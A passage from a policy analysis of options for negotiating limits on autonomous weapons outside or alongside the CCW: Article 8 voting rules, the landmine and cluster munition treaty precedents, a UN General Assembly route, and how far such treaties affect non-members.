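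Governments could submit a proposal at any time, even while the experts are working. But governments that have just agreed to two years of expert talks would have to explain why they were starting a parallel process. The explanation would be easier if the talks had failed in 2028.

The conference itself is less predictable, because Article 8 doesn't clearly set out how states would take decisions there. The article allows the conference to agree on protocols "with the full participation of all States represented", and says these protocols "shall be adopted in the same manner as this Convention".

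The 1980 precedent alone does not settle the matter. The United Nations' *Final Report of the Conference to the General Assembly* (1980) records that the conference "adopted" the convention and its first three protocols on 10 October, but it describes no voting rule. Rosert explains that the delegates took no vote because they could not agree on how to vote. A government that wants to keep its veto can therefore argue that "the same manner" means without a vote, which amounts to consensus. The opposing argument is that the phrase only requires a conference of states to adopt the text formally, as in 1980.

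The UN's lawyers have leaned towards the second reading. According to Rosert, the Office of Legal Affairs advised in 1995 that a procedure resulting from a failure to decide does not create a rule for later conferences, which are free to choose another. General treaty law also supports this reading. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention, an international conference adopts a treaty by two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses a different rule.

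Rosert proposes a similar arrangement for the CCW. States would still aim for consensus, but if they could not reach it, two-thirds of the members could adopt a text. She regards the change as a procedural decision that a majority could make.

There is a good legal case for voting, but politically the conference could easily return to consensus at the outset. It would have to adopt rules of procedure before anything else, and delegations that wanted a veto would point to more than forty years of CCW practice. If the president waited for everyone to agree on the rules, the conference could spend its whole time on them. A conference run by consensus would also be easier to block than the November meeting was, because Article 8 lets non-members participate fully. Egypt or North Korea, neither of which could block a CCW decision in Geneva, could block one there.

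If the president instead put the rules to a vote and won, the conference could adopt a protocol over Russian or American objections. Those governments might then deny that the protocol belonged to the CCW. It would still bind the states that joined it, but it would lose much of its advantage over a separate treaty, because that advantage comes from the main military powers accepting the CCW as the place for this work. Article 8 may be most useful as a threat, since it gives a reluctant government a reason to bargain in the expert group.

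### Landmines and cluster munitions

States have twice given up on the CCW and written a treaty elsewhere. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) describes both cases in detail and recommends them as models for autonomous weapons.

The landmine treaty followed the weak CCW rules of May 1996. That October, 75 governments met in Ottawa, where Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to return to sign a ban by the end of 1997. They drafted it at a series of conferences, adopted it in Oslo on 18 September 1997 and opened it for signature in December, when more than 120 states signed. It took effect on 1 March 1999.

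The ban on cluster munitions came about in much the same way. Several governments asked the CCW's 2006 Review Conference to negotiate a protocol, and others refused. On the last day, Norway announced it would start talks of its own. In February 2007, 46 states committed to concluding a treaty by the end of 2008, and 107 states adopted one in Dublin on 30 May 2008. It took effect in August 2010.

Both sets of talks allowed substantive decisions by a two-thirds majority, though the participants never had to use it. The admission rules probably did as much to speed up the talks. To participate fully in the final negotiations, a government first had to endorse a declaration committing it to the goal. Governments that would not do so could attend as observers. This prevented opponents from using the talks to reopen the question of whether there should be a treaty, which has taken up much of the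 last ten years in Geneva.

A few countries that want rules on autonomous weapons have used this method before. Austria, Ireland and Mexico belonged to the core groups behind the landmine treaty, the cluster munition treaty and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. All three also sponsored the October 2026 plan for a protocol within a year. The plan's other sponsors were Belgium, Brazil and New Zealand, which had each helped to lead one of the earlier efforts, and Panama, which had not.

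If states began negotiating in February 2027 and took 15 months, as the Oslo talks did, they would have a text by May 2028, before the experts are due to report. At the pace of the two earlier treaties, the new treaty would take effect between late 2029 and mid-2030.

That timetable may be optimistic. The campaigns against mines and cluster munitions each sought to ban a kind of weapon that soldiers could recognise by sight. Negotiators on autonomous weapons would have to decide which systems to ban, how to restrict the others, and when "the tanks in that valley" count as a specific target. They would at least have the experts' drafts to work from. Outside the CCW, they could start from the July 2026 version, which still had the rule on unpredictable effects, instead of the shorter text that everyone accepted in September.

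Negotiating a treaty outside the convention can make later agreement inside it harder, as happened with cluster munitions in 2011. The United States, Russia, China and other countries that had stayed out of the Dublin treaty negotiated a separate protocol in the CCW. The draft would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed states to keep many newer ones. At the Review Conference that November, about 50 states rejected it because it would have given legal approval to weapons that the Dublin treaty prohibited. The talks collapsed, and the largest holders of cluster munitions remained bound by neither text.

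Treaty supporters used the consensus rule to stop the major powers on that occasion, and they could do so again in 2028 if the experts produced a protocol that merely restated existing law. Whether they should is harder to judge, because a weak protocol on cluster munitions might have removed large numbers of old weapons from American, Russian and Chinese stocks, but it might also have given those countries a reason never to go further.

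### A vote in the General Assembly

States could move negotiations from the CCW to the General Assembly and still work within the UN. UNODA (2026) explains that the Assembly's disarmament committee follows the Assembly's own rules, which allow votes, while the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's permanent negotiating body in Geneva, has an explicit mandate to work by consensus. The CCW itself began in New York, where the Assembly decided in December 1977 to convene the conference that produced it.

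The Assembly cannot impose a treaty, but it can call a conference to negotiate one. In 2016, 123 states voted for a conference on banning nuclear weapons. The conference met in March 2017 and again in June and July, required a two-thirds majority for decisions, and adopted the treaty with one vote against and one abstention. Under a consensus rule, the single vote against would have blocked the treaty. Human Rights Watch attributes the speed of the negotiations partly to the nuclear-armed states' decision not to take part.

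The October 2026 call for talks on autonomous weapons had 163 votes, so treaty supporters could lose 40 and still match the support for the nuclear conference. They would certainly lose some, because the October resolution asked the CCW to negotiate. A government such as Japan, which wants the main producers to take part, could vote for talks in Geneva and against moving them to New York.

Compared with a process like Ottawa's, a UN conference is open to every state and doesn't depend on one government to host it. Opponents could also attend and propose weakening amendments, even if they could not block the result. Campaign groups and the ICRC would probably have less access. In 2017 they could not attend the closed meetings where states settled the final text.

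The General Assembly can also adopt a treaty that has failed in another forum. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, at a conference that required consensus. Five days later its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3.

Something similar could happen after 2028. If the experts completed a draft and one or two governments blocked it, the rest could turn it into a separate treaty and put it to a vote in New York, so the two years of work in Geneva would not be wasted. But the draft would already contain compromises made for the governments that blocked it. Supporters would have to either spend time renegotiating those compromises or accept weaker rules that had failed to win those governments over.

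### Whether a treaty works without the heaviest users

The usual objection to this is that the countries that matter most would stay out. China, Russia and the United States have joined neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munition treaty, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban. In 2021, Rosert raised another objection, arguing that governments opposed to new rules gradually adjust their positions when they keep hearing the arguments for those rules, and that this effect would fade if supporters met by themselves. The American record since then has not supported her argument.

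Advocates of leaving answer that such treaties also change how non-members behave. There is some evidence for this, but it is easy to overstate. Human Rights Watch reported in 2022 that the landmine treaty had led its members to destroy more than 55 million mines, and that members of the cluster munition treaty had destroyed 99 per cent of their declared stocks. Of non-members, it said only that many of the 47 that still had cluster munitions were phasing them out. Some of those weapons were old and unreliable, and armies might have retired them anyway.

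American conduct is a better test, and the evidence is mixed. In 2014 the United States limited its use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean peninsula, although it had not joined the treaty banning them. It dropped the limit in 2020 and restored it in 2022. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, stopped making them in 2016. The United States then sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Outside pressure seems to have influenced American policy while the United States had little use for the weapons, and much less once an ally at war asked for them.

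Russia and Ukraine, neither of them a party to the cluster munition treaty, have both used cluster munitions extensively since 2022. Lithuania withdrew from that treaty in 2025, and Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, have left the landmine treaty. All five except Finland also abstained in the General Assembly's 2024 vote on autonomous weapons, so a separate treaty might have few members in the part of Europe that expects to need these weapons most.

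Stigma may also work less well against autonomous weapons than against mines and cluster munitions. A surgeon can recognise a mine injury, and journalists can photograph the unexploded bomblets that lie in fields for years. But outsiders can rarely prove that software chose a drone's target, so a government could deny breaking the norm.

A separate treaty would probably put more pressure on governments in the middle. Britain wanted to keep some of its cluster munitions in 2008 but gave them up during the final talks in Dublin, under pressure from campaigners and other delegations. In Geneva, Britain and the other American allies that reportedly resisted binding rules in November can leave Russia to object. If Austria or Mexico invited them to negotiate a treaty, they would have to say publicly whether they would attend.

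In October, Belgium warned the General Assembly's disarmament committee that failure to adopt a treaty mandate "would significantly weaken stakeholders' confidence" in the CCW, Løvold reported. After the conference, some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to consider a process outside the current framework, according to The News International. Løvold concluded that governments serious about protecting people from autonomous weapons now have to look elsewhere.

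That may be premature for a government that thinks the United States could still accept a protocol, as it did in 2003. Such a government could take part in the 2027 expert sessions while sounding out others about a separate treaty, and judge from the first year whether the American position is changing. If it waited for a formal failure in November 2028, it would lose two years, and a reluctant state could prolong the delay by agreeing to another extension.
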